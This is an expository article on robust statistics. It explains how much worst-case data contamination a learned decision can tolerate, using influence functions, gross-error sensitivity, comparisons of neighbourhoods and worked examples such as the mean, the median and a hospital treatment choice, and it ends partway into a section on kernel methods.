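# How much data contamination a learned decision can tolerate: local robustness radii and their influence-function bounds

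## What does a robustness radius measure?

A learning method's robustness radius is the largest share of its data that could be corrupted, in the worst possible way, without moving the method's output further than its user will accept. If the radius is 1%, anyone could replace one-hundredth of the data distribution with anything and the output would stay within the accepted distance. Replacing slightly more could push it outside. The idea belongs to robust statistics, the study of procedures that still work when their assumptions are slightly wrong. It applies to anything fitted to data, from a plain average to a neural network's weights or a policy for choosing between medical treatments.

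### The learned decision

We treat the data as draws from a probability distribution P, and the fitting rule as a function that takes in a distribution and returns a decision. The decision can be a parameter, a policy or a choice among options. The learned decision, h*, is the decision that the rule returns from P.

The standard rule is empirical risk minimisation. Each candidate decision h has a loss ℓ(h, z) on each data point z, a number that is large when h does badly on z. The rule picks the candidate with the least average loss:

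h* = the h that minimises E_P[ℓ(h, Z)]

Here E_P means the average over points Z drawn from P. In practice we don't know P and have only n observations. "Empirical" means averaging over those observations instead, which is the same as applying the rule to a distribution with weight 1/n on each observation.

Different losses give different decisions. With the squared loss (h − z)², the derivative of the average loss is 2(h − E_P[Z]), which is zero when h equals the mean, so the learned decision is the mean. With the absolute loss |h − z|, the learned decision is the median. Computing a mean counts as learning because it is empirical risk minimisation with a single parameter, and it is simple enough that a reader can check every claim about it by hand.

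Bad data is a constant problem for systems trained on scraped text, human ratings or logged outcomes of past decisions. Some of the text is false, and somebody may have planted it. Some raters misread the question or click at random. Some outcomes end up in the wrong row of the log. The people who build the system know this but can't tell which records are bad.

Cleaning the data first can miss outliers, for two reasons given in the lecture notes *Short course on robust statistics* (2025). Outliers can be hard to recognise without a fairly robust estimate to compare them with, and several can mask one another so that the analyst rejects none of them. Attackers make cleaning even harder, because they choose where to put the bad data. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Robust Estimators* (Lai and Bayraktar, 2018) reviews several such attacks, including ones that insert carefully chosen points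 into the training data of regression models and of support vector machines, a type of classifier.

### Contamination

The usual model of bad data comes from the statistician Peter Huber, who introduced it in 1964 while studying how to estimate the centre of a distribution. Something else takes the place of a share ε of the distribution:

P_ε = (1 − ε)P + εQ

The share ε is the contamination level, and the distribution Q that supplies this share is the contamination direction. A point drawn from P_ε comes from Q with probability ε and from P otherwise. Huber had in mind measurements that follow a normal curve except for a fraction with gross errors. But the model puts no restriction on Q, which can be spread widely or concentrated entirely on a single point z.

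Frank Hampel, the other founder of the field, later explained that statisticians had long known their models were only approximately true, but that "approximately" had no general mathematical meaning. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits Huber's paper with the first encompassing definitions of the term and therefore calls it the founding paper of the "stability theory of statistical procedures".

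For small ε, the contaminated distribution P_ε is close to P in the probabilities it gives to falling at or below any value t. The *Short course on robust statistics* shows that these probabilities differ by at most ε between the two distributions, whatever Q is. So 1% contamination never shifts such a probability by more than one percentage point. Under some rules, the learned decision also moves only slightly, but under others, including the mean, an adversary can move it as far as they like with an arbitrarily small ε.

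### The radius

Write h_ε for the decision that the rule returns from P_ε, and let r be the tolerance, the largest change in the decision that the user accepts. The robustness radius is

ε_rob(r) = sup { ε < 1 : ‖h_ε − h*‖ ≤ r for every direction Q }

The bars ‖·‖ measure distance between decisions, and "sup" means the largest value, or the limit the values approach if there is no largest one. The radius is therefore the largest contamination level at which the decision stays within tolerance of h*, even in the worst case.

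*On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) defines a "local decision robustness radius" of this form for learned decisions. It is narrower than the formula above because it covers only decisions that minimise conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share of cases, and only directions that consist of one repeated point. It is local because it tracks only the solution near the original h*, even if others exist elsewhere.

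The definition fixes the level ε first and then takes the worst Q, so a user of the radius only needs to bound the amount of bad data and doesn't have to guess what it looks like. For example, if an audit supports the claim that at most 0.5% of a log is corrupt, and the radius is 1%, then the decision is within tolerance of the one that clean data would have given, whatever the corrupt entries contain.

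That inference assumes that a rule which survives 1% contamination also survives 0.5%. This sounds too obvious to need an argument, but there is a short one. Let ε′ be smaller than ε. Then

(1 − ε′)P + ε′Q = (1 − ε)P + ε[(1 − ε′/ε)P + (ε′/ε)Q]

The bracket on the right is itself a distribution, a blend of P and Q. So contamination at the lower level is a special case of contamination at the higher level, one in which part of the replacement happens to be good data. A rule that tolerates every direction at ε therefore tolerates every direction at ε′. (The argument needs Q to range over blends. If a definition admits only single repeated points, the conclusion may still hold, but someone has to prove it separately.)

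Huber took ε as known and looked for the estimator that does best in the worst case. For example, the *Short course on robust statistics* proves that for symmetric distributions with a single peak, the median has the smallest worst-case bias among estimators that shift by *a* whenever every data point shifts by *a*. To find the robustness radius, we instead fix the rule and the tolerance and solve for ε. This suits someone who already has a trained system and wants to know how much bad data it can take.

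The definition measures distance from h*, the decision that P would have produced without contamination. If P represents the world poorly, h* is a poor decision, and a large radius means only that contamination won't move it far.

### The mean, worked in full

Take one-dimensional data with mean 0, let every value lie between −B and B, and let the learned decision be the mean. Put all the contamination on a single point z in the same range. Then

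h_ε = (1 − ε)·0 + ε·z = εz

Since h* is 0, the decision moves by ε|z|. An adversary gains nothing by spreading the contamination out, because the decision then moves by ε times the mean of Q, and that mean also lies between −B and B. The worst choice is z = B or z = −B, which moves the decision by εB. This stays within tolerance exactly when εB ≤ r, so for any tolerance smaller than B

ε_rob(r) = r/B

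With B = 10 and r = 0.1, the radius is 1%. Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 records average 0 and the other 100 each equal 10. The total is 1,000, so the average is 0.1, exactly at the tolerance. If 101 records equal 10 and the rest still average 0, the average is 0.101, and the decision is outside the tolerance.

If the clean data has mean m instead of 0, the contaminated mean is (1 − ε)m + εz, and the decision moves by ε|z − m|. The adversary has more room on one side, where the farthest allowed point is B + |m| from m, so the radius shrinks to r/(B + |m|). With m = 5 and the other numbers unchanged, the radius is about 0.67%.

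The same arithmetic applies to a choice between two options. Suppose a hospital adopts a treatment if its average recorded benefit is positive, recorded benefits range from −10 to 10, and the average is 0.2. In the worst case, every contaminated record is −10, and the average becomes (1 − ε)·0.2 − 10ε. This reaches zero at ε = 0.2/10.2, or just under 2%. Since no change in a choice like this is tolerable, the radius is the level of contamination at which the choice flips.

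Without the limit B, the radius is zero for every tolerance r, because for any ε > 0 an adversary can move the mean by more than r with a point z beyond r/ε. At a contamination level of one in a million, a value of 200,000 shifts the mean by 0.2, twice the tolerance in the example. Statisticians say that the mean has a breakdown point of zero. The breakdown point is the smallest contamination level at which an adversary can push the decision arbitrarily far.

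So the 1% depends as much on the limits on the bad data as on the mean. If the clean values all lie between −3 and 3 but the database accepts anything from −10 to 10, B is 10. A filter that rejects everything outside −3 to 3 raises the radius to about 3.3% without changing the rule or the clean data. Human ratings on a fixed scale have such a limit built in, but logged sums of money often don't.

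Collecting more data doesn't help either. Contamination of 1% at the value 10 shifts the mean by 0.1 at any sample size, while the sampling error shrinks as the data grows. With a standard deviation of 3 and a million observations, the typical sampling error of the mean is 3/√1,000,000 = 0.003, so the shift is more than thirty times as large. An ordinary confidence interval around the contaminated mean will be narrow but centered about 0.1 away from the true mean.

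### The influence function

The mean is an easy case because h_ε has an exact formula. Most learned decisions have no such formula, and finding the radius directly would mean refitting the rule under every possible Q at every contamination level. Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis avoided this by treating the estimator as a function of the distribution, as above, and taking its derivative. He developed the method in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974).

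Let the contamination consist of a single repeated point z. The influence function at z is the rate at which the decision moves, per unit of contamination, as the level goes to zero:

IF(z) = lim (h_ε − h*)/ε as ε → 0

For a mean with centre m, the fraction is ((1 − ε)m + εz − m)/ε, which equals z − m for every ε > 0. The influence of a point z therefore grows in proportion to its distance from m, without bound.

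The median's influence function, by contrast, is 1/(2f(m)) for every point above the median m and −1/(2f(m)) for every point below it, where f(m) is the density of the data at the median. An extreme outlier shifts the median no more than a point just above it does, because the median depends only on how many points lie on each side. For a standard normal distribution, f(m) is about 0.399, so the influence is about 1.25 in either direction. The median can still be very sensitive if there is hardly any data near it, because f(m) is then close to zero and the influence is very large.

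Since the radius concerns the worst contamination, what it needs from the influence function is its largest size. Hampel called this the gross-error sensitivity:

γ* = sup over z of ‖IF(z)‖

Lai and Bayraktar describe the gross-error sensitivity as a measure of the influence of the worst outliers. For the mean, it is B when the data are centred and lie between −B and B, and infinite when the data are unbounded. For the median of a standard normal distribution, it is about 1.25, even though the data are unbounded.

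The *Short course on robust statistics* reproduces Huber's comparison of Hampel's concepts to the engineering of a bridge. The influence function describes the effect of an infinitesimal disturbance, and the breakdown point is the size of disturbance that brings the bridge down. In those terms, the robustness radius is the weight at which the deck sags by more than the engineers allow, which may be far below the weight that brings the bridge down.

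The gross-error sensitivity γ* gives a quick estimate of that limit. If the decision kept moving at this initial worst-case rate, it would reach the tolerance r at the contamination level r/γ*, the first-order radius. For the mean of centred data, this is r/B, which equals the exact radius because the mean changes linearly with ε. The median changes nonlinearly, so r/γ* only approximates its exact radius.

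## Which choices in the definition change the answer?

The robustness radius depends on which bad data we guard against, how we measure the change in the decision, and how we measure the amount of contamination. The same rule on the same data can have a radius of 9% under one set of choices and 100% under another. These choices can also change which of two rules is more robust.

### Directions

The definition of the radius allows any contamination direction Q, but the gross-error sensitivity γ* covers only single repeated points. To first order, this makes no difference. When Q is spread over many points, the decision initially moves at the average of the influence function over Q. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (Lam, 2013) gives this formula for expected costs. An average can't be larger in size than the largest value being averaged, so spread-out contamination never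 moves the decision faster at first than the worst single point does.

At larger contamination levels, considering only contamination at a single value can miss the worst case. Suppose the learned decision is the variance of the data, every clean record is 0, and the database accepts values from −10 to 10. If a share ε of the records becomes 10, the variance is 100ε(1 − ε). If the tolerance is 9, the variance reaches it at ε = 10%, peaks at 25 when ε = 50%, and falls back to 9 at ε = 90%, because nearly all the records are identical again. An adversary who splits the bad records evenly between 10 and −10 produces a larger variance. The mean stays at 0, so the variance is 100ε, which reaches the tolerance at ε = 9% and keeps rising as ε grows.

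The radius is therefore 9% when every direction is allowed. When only single points are allowed, the tolerance first fails just above 10%, but the formula for the radius returns 100% because it takes the supremum of all the levels that pass, including some close to 100%. The definition by Mulumudi and colleagues combines single points with a supremum. The proof of their lower bound still holds because it covers every sufficiently small level, but anyone who computes such a radius numerically should stop at the first failure. Allowing arbitrary Q removes the problem because the set of contaminated distributions at each level then contains the sets at all lower levels.

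The answer also depends on which parts of a record can be wrong. Werner (2022), in *Global quantitative robustness of regression feed-forward neural networks*, distinguishes contamination of the responses, of the predictors, and of individual cells in the data table. Suppose a line through the origin, y = hx, is fitted by least absolute error. A record with a wrong y contributes at most |x| to the derivative of the loss with respect to h, however wrong y is, whereas a wrong x can make that contribution arbitrarily large. The radius can therefore be well above zero if the clean predictors are bounded and only responses can be bad, but it is zero if predictors can take any value. If instead 1% of cells are bad, independently of one another, in a table with 20 columns, about 18% of rows contain at least one bad cell, so a radius of 5% of rows offers no protection.

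### Tolerance

The simplest tolerance is a limit on how far the parameters can move, but it depends on the units. A model that predicts weight from height might have a coefficient of 0.50 kilograms per centimetre, which is 50 kilograms per metre. If contamination changes the coefficient to 0.51 kilograms per centimetre, it moves by 0.01 in those units but by 1 in kilograms per metre. The same change is therefore within a tolerance of 0.1 if height is measured in centimetres but exceeds it if height is measured in metres, even though the predictions are identical.

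A tolerance on predictions avoids this, but the user then has to specify the inputs. In a model that predicts weight from height with no intercept, changing the coefficient by 0.01 kilograms per centimetre moves the prediction by 1.8 kilograms for someone 180 centimetres tall and by 0.9 kilograms for a child half that height.

Another option is to limit the extra loss, meaning how much worse the contaminated decision does than h* on the clean distribution. Near an optimum with curvature c, a shift of size d adds about ½cd² to the loss. The squared loss for a mean has curvature 2, so the extra loss is d², and an extra loss of 0.01 corresponds to a shift of 0.1. For centred data between −10 and 10, both tolerances give the radius of 1% found earlier. Halving the permitted extra loss to 0.005 only reduces the permitted shift to 0.071 and the radius to 0.71%. With curvature 0.02 instead of 2,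 an extra loss of 0.01 would permit a shift of 1, so in flat regions a shift can exceed a parameter tolerance while the loss hardly changes.

Extra loss is hard to measure if the test data are also contaminated. In *Robust Statistics meets elicitability*, Werner (2024) simulated a regression in which 5% of the errors came from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. On test data with the same contamination, the true coefficients appeared about as good as the least-squares estimates, and slightly worse at some sample sizes. The true coefficients did better once Werner removed the contaminated test cases, which is possible only in a simulation.

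For a choice between options, the natural tolerance is no change in the choice. The hospital in the earlier example adopts a treatment if the average benefit is positive, and its choice flips at just under 2% contamination. Suppose it has 10,000 records with a standard deviation of 3 and requires statistical significance, so the average must exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 0.059. Lowering the average from 0.2 to 0.059 with bad records of −10 takes about 1.38% contamination. The bad records also raise the standard error from 0.030 to 0.032, which reduces the contamination needed to about 1.35%. The stricter rule protects patients better against chance results, but less contamination is enough to reverse a decision to adopt the treatment.

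*The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) covers in general how contamination can flip a test's result, tracking its effect on both the estimate and the standard error. In the paper's simulations with normal data, findings of weak effects took the smallest share of contaminated data to overturn, and larger samples raised that share only slightly.

Reversing the sign of an estimate can also take far more contamination than shifting it slightly. *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* (2017) uses a definition under which a correlation estimate breaks down when contamination gives perfectly correlated variables a negative correlation. Suppose two raters score every item +1 or −1, use both scores equally often and always agree. If a share ε of the items become disagreements, split evenly between (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), the correlation falls from 1 to 1 − 2ε. With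 a tolerance of 0.1, the radius is 5%, but the correlation becomes negative only when ε exceeds 50%.

### The kind of neighbourhood

Contamination is one of several ways to describe the distributions close to P. To compare them, suppose half the clean values are −3 and half are 3, so the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 3. Bad values can lie anywhere between −10 and 10, the learned decision is the mean, and the tolerance is 0.1. Contaminating a fraction ε of the data moves the mean by up to 10ε, so the radius is 1%.

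Much work on robust optimisation uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead. The divergence of Q from P is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of Q's probabilities divided by P's, and a ball of radius η contains every distribution whose divergence from P is at most η. Lam proved that, for small η, the mean can move within this ball by about

σ√(2η)

where σ is the standard deviation under P. The theorem requires data that vary and whose tails are light enough.

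The square root comes from the adversary's best strategy, which is to multiply the probability of each value x by a factor proportional to e^(βx). For small β, this moves the mean by about βσ² and produces a divergence of about ½β²σ². Setting that divergence equal to η and solving for β gives the formula.

With σ = 3, a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.01 lets the mean move by about 0.42, and one of radius 0.0001 lets it move by about 0.042. Contamination fractions of 0.01 and 0.0001 move it by 0.1 and 0.001. The tolerance of 0.1 in the mean therefore corresponds to a Kullback-Leibler radius of about 0.00056 or a contamination fraction of 1%. The radius looks much worse, but both figures describe the same rule on the same data in different units.

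The adversaries also differ in which values they can add to the data. A Kullback-Leibler ball around P contains only distributions that put no probability where P has none (*Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2024). Its adversary can make the existing values −3 and 3 more or less common but can't insert a 10. So the clean data's spread determines the Kullback-Leibler radius, while the range of permitted bad values determines the contamination radius.

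The choice of neighborhood can change which of two rules is more robust. For standard normal data, the mean moves by about √(2η) in a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius η and the median by about 1.25√(2η), so the mean is more robust. Under contamination by unbounded values, the median is more robust because its radius is positive, while the mean's is zero. The influence function explains both results. Its standard deviation over the clean data determines the first-order effect in a Kullback-Leibler ball, and its maximum absolute value determines the effect under contamination.

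Changing what the adversary may remove gives two more neighbourhoods. Under contamination, every event keeps at least a share 1 − ε of its original probability, so the adversary can't single out low values for removal. Trimming lets the adversary delete a chosen share of the data but add nothing. Total variation allows both deletion and addition, and measures the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, show that a total-variation ball contains the contamination and trimming sets of the same size. Wasserstein distance instead depends on how far each piece of probability moves.

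| Neighbourhood | What the adversary may do | Largest shift of the mean | Radius at tolerance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Replace a representative share ε with values up to 10 | 10ε | 1% |
| Trimming | Delete a chosen share ε | 3ε/(1 − ε) | 3.2% |
| Total variation | Replace a chosen share ε with values up to 10 | 13ε | 0.77% |
| Kullback-Leibler | Reweight existing values | about 3√(2η) | about 0.00056 |
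| Wasserstein | Move values, at a cost of share times distance | w, the radius | 0.1, in the units of the data |

Total variation describes an attacker who can choose which records to overwrite, and Ke and Avella Medina use total-variation balls as the large-sample counterpart of such attacks. With 10,000 records, this attacker would change −3s to 10s, and the 77th change would push the mean outside the tolerance. If the overwritten records are a representative sample instead, the mean stays within the tolerance for up to 100 changes.

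Some radii convert into one another. Papamichalis, Ruane and colleagues (2026) note in *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* that a broad family of divergences agrees with Kullback-Leibler for small radii, up to a constant factor. For example, a chi-squared radius of 0.02 is roughly a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.01. No such factor exists for contamination, because a single bad record outside the range of the clean data makes the Kullback-Leibler divergence infinite.

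Robust optimisation also tends to use these sets to measure the worst-case expected loss of a fixed decision, whereas the robustness radius depends on how far refitting would move the decision. Papamichalis and colleagues find that, in their setting, a Kullback-Leibler radius of C raises the worst-case expected squared loss by a fraction of about 2√C, or 20% at C = 0.01, but this increase does not directly measure that movement.

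Even under contamination, the shift is proportional to ε only because the bad values have a limited range. Suppose instead that individual values have no fixed limit, but the bad data can add at most 100 to the average squared value. An adversary who controls a share ε of the data can then use values as large as 10/√ε and shift the mean by 10√ε, so the radius at tolerance 0.1 falls from 1% to 0.01%. Mulumudi and colleagues similarly prove that the CVaR of a fixed decision can change in proportion to the square root of the total-variation distance if the losses have finite variance but no fixed bound.

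If contamination can lie anywhere, the worst-case expected loss can be infinite. Chen and colleagues therefore learn a bounded region that contains most of the clean data, allow arbitrary contamination inside it, and control what lies outside it with a condition on the tails.

### Maximum bias and breakdown

Robust statisticians usually fix the contamination level ε and find the largest possible change in the decision. This largest change, as a function of ε, is called the maximum-bias curve. *Robust Estimation and Inference with Categorical Data* (2024) adapts the curve's definition from a standard textbook by Huber and Ronchetti. To find the robustness radius, we instead fix the tolerated change and use the same curve to find the corresponding contamination level.

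For the median of standard normal data, for example, the worst contamination puts every bad value far to one side, say the right. The median is then the point t at which the clean data below it make up half of all the data, so (1 − ε)F(t) = ½, where F(t) is the probability that a clean value is at most t. The median shifts by 0.14 at 10% contamination, 0.43 at 25% and 0.97 at 40%, and the shift grows without limit as ε approaches 50%. A tolerance of 0.43 therefore gives a radius of 25%.

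*Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) defines the breakdown point as the contamination level at which the curve becomes infinite. This is the limit of the radius as the tolerance grows without bound. For the median it is 50%, whatever the spread of the data. But if the normal data are ten times as spread out, the radius at a tolerance of 0.43 drops from 25% to about 3%, so the breakdown point is of very little use to someone who cares about shifts of that size.

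Ke and Avella Medina give this reason for their threshold breakdown point, the smallest share of an actual data set that someone must change to move an estimate by a set amount. For example, the eleven values 1 to 11 have a median of 6. Replacing the lowest value with a huge number moves the median to 7, and replacing the lowest two moves it to 8. Moving it by 2 therefore takes two records out of eleven, or 18%. Overwriting the records at one end with extreme values at the other also gives the exact threshold breakdown point for a wide class of estimators of a distribution's centre.

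### The radius of stability and info-gap theory

Control theory and operations research have a similar measure called the radius of stability. It is the radius of the largest ball around a parameter's assumed value that contains only stable values. For example, a system that multiplies its state by a number p at each step is stable, meaning its state settles to zero, if p lies between −1 and 1. If the engineer's value for p is 0.8, the radius of stability is 0.2, because a larger error could make the system unstable. The robustness radius has the same form, but the ball is centred on the clean distribution P, and the requirement is that the decision stays within tolerance rather than that the system stays stable.

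Info-gap decision theory, which Yakov Ben-Haim developed for choices under severe uncertainty, ranks options by a measure of this kind. The analyst starts from a best estimate of some unknown quantity, surrounds it with ever larger sets of alternatives, and sets a minimum acceptable performance. An option's robustness is the size of the largest set in which it meets that minimum for every alternative, and the analyst prefers the most robust option.

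Sniedovich, in *Robust decision making in the face of severe uncertainty*, objects that this is just a radius of stability, which engineers use for small errors around a trusted value. Under severe uncertainty, the estimate may be a wild guess, and the values near it may be far from the true one. He compares the method to judging the resilience of Australia by examining Melbourne and its surroundings.

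Suppose the estimate is 0 but the truth could be anywhere from −100 to 100. Option A performs acceptably only between −1 and 1. Option B performs acceptably everywhere except between 0.8 and 0.9. Info-gap robustness is 1 for A and 0.8 for B, so the analyst picks A, which fails across 99% of the range.

Info-gap's defenders reply that the sets have no outer limit. The analyst calculates how wrong the estimate could be before the option fails, without assuming that the truth is close to the estimate, and the answer can be large. This is a fair reply to the charge that the method considers only small errors. It doesn't justify the choice between A and B, though, because the calculation for B stops at the first failure and leaves out B's good performance everywhere beyond it.

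How much this matters for contaminated data depends on what the user knows. Sniedovich quotes the economists Brock and Durlauf, who argue that local analysis suits a policymaker with enough information to identify a set of models near a baseline. An audit showing that at most 0.5% of a log is corrupt provides such information. A hospital that fits its policy to another country's patients lacks it, because every record may be accurate and still come from the wrong population.

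Even with a good audit, the analyst has the contaminated log, not P. For the mean, centring the definition on the log instead of P changes the answer only slightly. If the log's average is 0, a share ε of its records is bad, and values can reach 10, the clean average could be as far as 10ε/(1 − ε) from 0. This distance stays within 0.1 up to a contamination level of 0.99%, compared with 1% when P is at the centre.

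## How does the influence function bound the radius, and how accurate is the bound?

We can compute the first-order radius r/γ* from just the clean fit and the influence function. This estimate is usually accurate for small tolerances, but the true radius can be much smaller or even zero. To turn the estimate into a guarantee, we need to know more about the losses.

### Deriving the first-order radius

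Let g(h, z) be the gradient of the loss ℓ(h, z) with respect to the decision h. It describes how the loss at z changes as the decision changes. At the optimum, the gradients average to zero:

E_P[g(h*, Z)] = 0

This is called the stationarity equation. Now let copies of a single point z make up a share ε of the data. The new decision h_ε satisfies

(1 − ε)E_P[g(h_ε, Z)] + εg(h_ε, z) = 0

We usually can't solve this for h_ε, but we can find how fast h_ε moves at first by differentiating both sides with respect to ε and setting ε to zero. The change in the weights contributes g(h*, z) − E_P[g(h*, Z)], which is just g(h*, z) because the average is zero. The change in the decision contributes H·IF(z), where H is the curvature of the average loss at h*. With several parameters, H is a matrix of second derivatives. The two contributions must add up to zero, so

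IF(z) = −H⁻¹g(h*, z)

The influence of a point is therefore minus the inverse curvature times the gradient at that point.

This calculation assumes that a solution h_ε exists near h* and changes smoothly with ε. The implicit function theorem guarantees both for small enough ε if the contaminated average gradient is smooth near h* and H is invertible. If h* is a minimum of the average loss, invertibility means that the loss curves upwards in every direction there, which rules out flat optima.

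The formula gives the same influence functions found earlier. The squared loss has gradient 2(h − z) and curvature 2, so the influence of a point z on the mean h* is z − h*. The absolute loss has gradient 1 or −1, and its average has curvature 2f(m) at the median m, where f is the density of the data. A point's influence on the median is therefore 1/(2f(m)) if the point lies above the median and −1/(2f(m)) if it lies below.

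Taking the largest influence over all points gives the gross-error sensitivity:

γ* = sup over z of ‖H⁻¹g(h*, z)‖

To first order, contamination at level ε moves the decision by at most γ*ε, which reaches the tolerance r at the first-order radius r/γ*.

### A coarser bound

In a model with many parameters, it can be hard to find the point with the largest influence. A simpler bound treats the curvature and the gradients separately:

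γ* ≤ ‖H⁻¹‖ · sup ‖g(h*, z)‖

Here ‖H⁻¹‖ is the largest factor by which H⁻¹ can stretch a vector. At a local minimum, it equals one divided by the smallest curvature in any direction.

The coarser bound on γ*, ‖H⁻¹‖ times the largest gradient, can be much larger than γ* itself. Suppose we fit a line y = a + bx by least squares, x is −0.1 or 0.1 equally often, and every record, clean or contaminated, is at most 10 above or below the fitted line. The curvature is 2 for the intercept but only 0.02 for the slope, so ‖H⁻¹‖ is 50. The largest gradient is about 20, so the coarser bound is about 1,000. But γ* is only about 100, because the gradients point mostly along the intercept, where the curvature is high. At a tolerance of 0.1, the first-order radius is therefore 0.1%, while the coarser bound gives 0.01%. If we rescale x to −1 and 1, the two agree, although a tolerance on the slope then means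 something different.

Mulumudi and colleagues state a bound of the coarser kind for decisions that minimise CVaR, where the curvature matrix also covers the tail threshold:

ε_rob(r) ≥ r / (C · ‖H⁻¹‖ · sup ‖g(h*, z)‖)

The bound applies to tolerances below some limit r₀, and the constant C allows for what the linear approximation omits. The result shows how the radius scales with the tolerance, the curvature and the gradients, but it gives no values for C or r₀, so it can't be used to calculate a percentage.

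### The remainder must be small for all points at once

For each point z, the decision moves by ε‖IF(z)‖ plus a remainder that becomes negligible as ε shrinks. But the radius concerns an adversary who chooses z knowing ε. If the remainder becomes negligible only at a much smaller ε for some points than for others, the adversary can pick a point where the linear approximation is still badly wrong.

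For example, suppose a shop estimates its average price per unit by dividing total revenue by total units, and records returns as negative units. This is empirical risk minimisation with the loss ½uh² − vh for a record with u units and revenue v. Clean records average one unit and $10 of revenue, so h* is 10. Bad records can have any number of units, but their revenue is always $1 more than $10 per unit would give. The gradient at h* is −1 for every bad record, and the curvature is 1, so every bad record has an influence of 1. With a tolerance of $0.10, the first-order radius is 10%.

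The exact price under contamination by copies of one such record is

h_ε = 10 + ε/(1 − ε + εu)

If 1% of the records are returns of 98 units, the denominator is 0.01 and the price rises by a dollar. At a contamination level of 0.01%, the same returns would raise the price by only about a hundredth of a cent, but returns of 9,998 units would raise it by a dollar. The adversary can cause the same increase at any contamination level by making the returns large enough, so the true radius is zero. If the shop's system rejects returns of more than 50 units, the radius rises to about 1.6%, still far below 10%.

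Mulumudi and colleagues' proof of their bound has a gap. It starts from differentiability in each fixed direction and then bounds the worst direction, without showing that the remainder is small in all directions at once. How small ε must be may therefore depend on the direction. The bound needs the extra assumption that the remainder is uniformly small in all directions, unless one can prove this for the losses in question.

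### Correcting for the remainder

Suppose we know a number K such that, in every direction and at every level up to some limit ε₀, the decision moves by at most γ*ε + Kε². Solving γ*ε + Kε² = r then gives a true lower bound on the radius:

ε_rob(r) ≥ 2r / (γ* + √(γ*² + 4Kr))

This holds if the right-hand side is at most ε₀. For small tolerances, the right-hand side is close to r/γ* − Kr²/γ*³, so the correction matters less as r shrinks.

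To see what K depends on, take a decision with one parameter and differentiate the stationarity equation a second time. The coefficient of ε² in the decision's movement is

IF(z)(1 − H_z/H) − T·IF(z)²/(2H)

Here H_z is the curvature of the loss at the bad point z, and T is the third derivative of the average clean loss at h*, which measures how quickly the curvature changes. For the mean, H_z equals H and T is zero, so the coefficient is zero and the first-order radius is exact. In the shop example, H_z is the number of units u and the coefficient is 1 − u, whose magnitude grows without limit as the returns get larger. A finite K therefore requires a limit on the curvature of the bad points' losses, and that curvature doesn't appear in the influence function.

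The ε² term can also make the first-order radius too cautious. Suppose we fit a line through the origin by least squares, every clean x is −1 or 1, bad records can have x as large as 3, and no record is more than 1 from the fitted line. At a tolerance of 0.1, the first-order radius is 3.3%, but the exact radius is 4.5%. The exact radius is larger because the loss at a bad record with x = 3 has nine times the curvature of the clean average, so the record's gradient shrinks quickly as the line moves towards it.

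Knowing K also makes the constants in the coarser bound explicit. If γ = ‖H⁻¹‖ · sup ‖g(h*, z)‖, then C = 2 works for every tolerance up to 2γ²/K, provided the resulting contamination level is below ε₀. When K is large, the bound covers only tiny tolerances.

### Strongly convex losses

For some losses we can skip the linear approximation. A loss is μ-strongly convex if its curvature is at least μ in every direction, at every h. Suppose this holds for the loss on every data point, clean or contaminated, and that no data point's gradient at h* has norm greater than G.

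The contaminated average loss is then μ-strongly convex too. Its gradient at h* is (1 − ε) times zero plus ε times an average of the bad points' gradients, so its size is at most εG. Strong convexity means that the gradient changes by at least μd between two decisions a distance d apart. At the new minimum h_ε the gradient is zero, so between h* and h_ε it changes by at most εG. This gives

‖h_ε − h*‖ ≤ εG/μ

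and therefore

ε_rob(r) ≥ min(1, rμ/G)

The bound holds for every direction Q, including mixtures of many points, and at every contamination level. For the mean of centred data between −B and B, μ is 2 and G is 2B, so the bound is r/B, which equals the radius.

Many useful losses are convex but not strongly convex. The absolute loss, for instance, consists of two straight lines and has no curvature on either side of its kink. A similar argument still works if every loss is convex, no gradient at h* is larger than G, and the clean average loss has curvature at least μ within a distance r of h*. Consider a candidate decision at distance exactly r. Moving it further out raises the clean average loss at a rate of at least μr and lowers the loss at any bad point at a rate of at most G. If (1 − ε)μr is larger than εG, moving out raises the contaminated loss, so the minimum must lie within distance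 r. The radius is therefore at least

rμ/(G + rμ)

The shop example meets neither set of conditions, because the loss at a record with negative units curves downwards.

### Testing the bounds on the median

The median of standard normal data has a simple exact radius to compare these bounds with. As shown earlier, the worst contamination shifts the median to the point t where (1 − ε)Φ(t) = ½, with Φ(t) the probability that a standard normal value is at most t. Setting t = r gives

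ε_rob(r) = 1 − 1/(2Φ(r))

The gross-error sensitivity is √(π/2), or about 1.253. K = 2.2 is large enough for the second-order bound at contamination levels up to 30%, as one can check from the exact formula. For the convex bound, G is 1 and μ is twice the normal density at r.

| Tolerance r | Exact radius | First-order radius r/γ* | Second-order bound | Convex bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.38% | 7.98% | 7.10% | 7.36% |
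| 0.5 | 27.69% | 39.89% | 27.05% | 26.04% |
| 1 | 40.57% | 79.79% | outside its range | 32.61% |

The first-order radius, r/γ*, is 8% too high at a tolerance of 0.1, 44% too high at 0.5, and nearly twice the true value at 1. At a tolerance of 1, it implies that the median can withstand 79% contamination, but the median's breakdown point is 50%.

The other two bounds stay below the exact radius wherever they apply. The convex bound is nearly exact at a tolerance of 0.1 and needs no separate estimate of K. It becomes looser at larger tolerances because it uses the smallest curvature within distance r, and the normal density decreases with distance from the centre.

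### Kernel methods

Kernel methods, which include support vector machines, predict by comparing a new input with the training inputs, using a kernel k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. They choose a prediction function f that minimises the average loss plus a penalty λ‖f‖², where λ sets how strongly the penalty favours simple functions.

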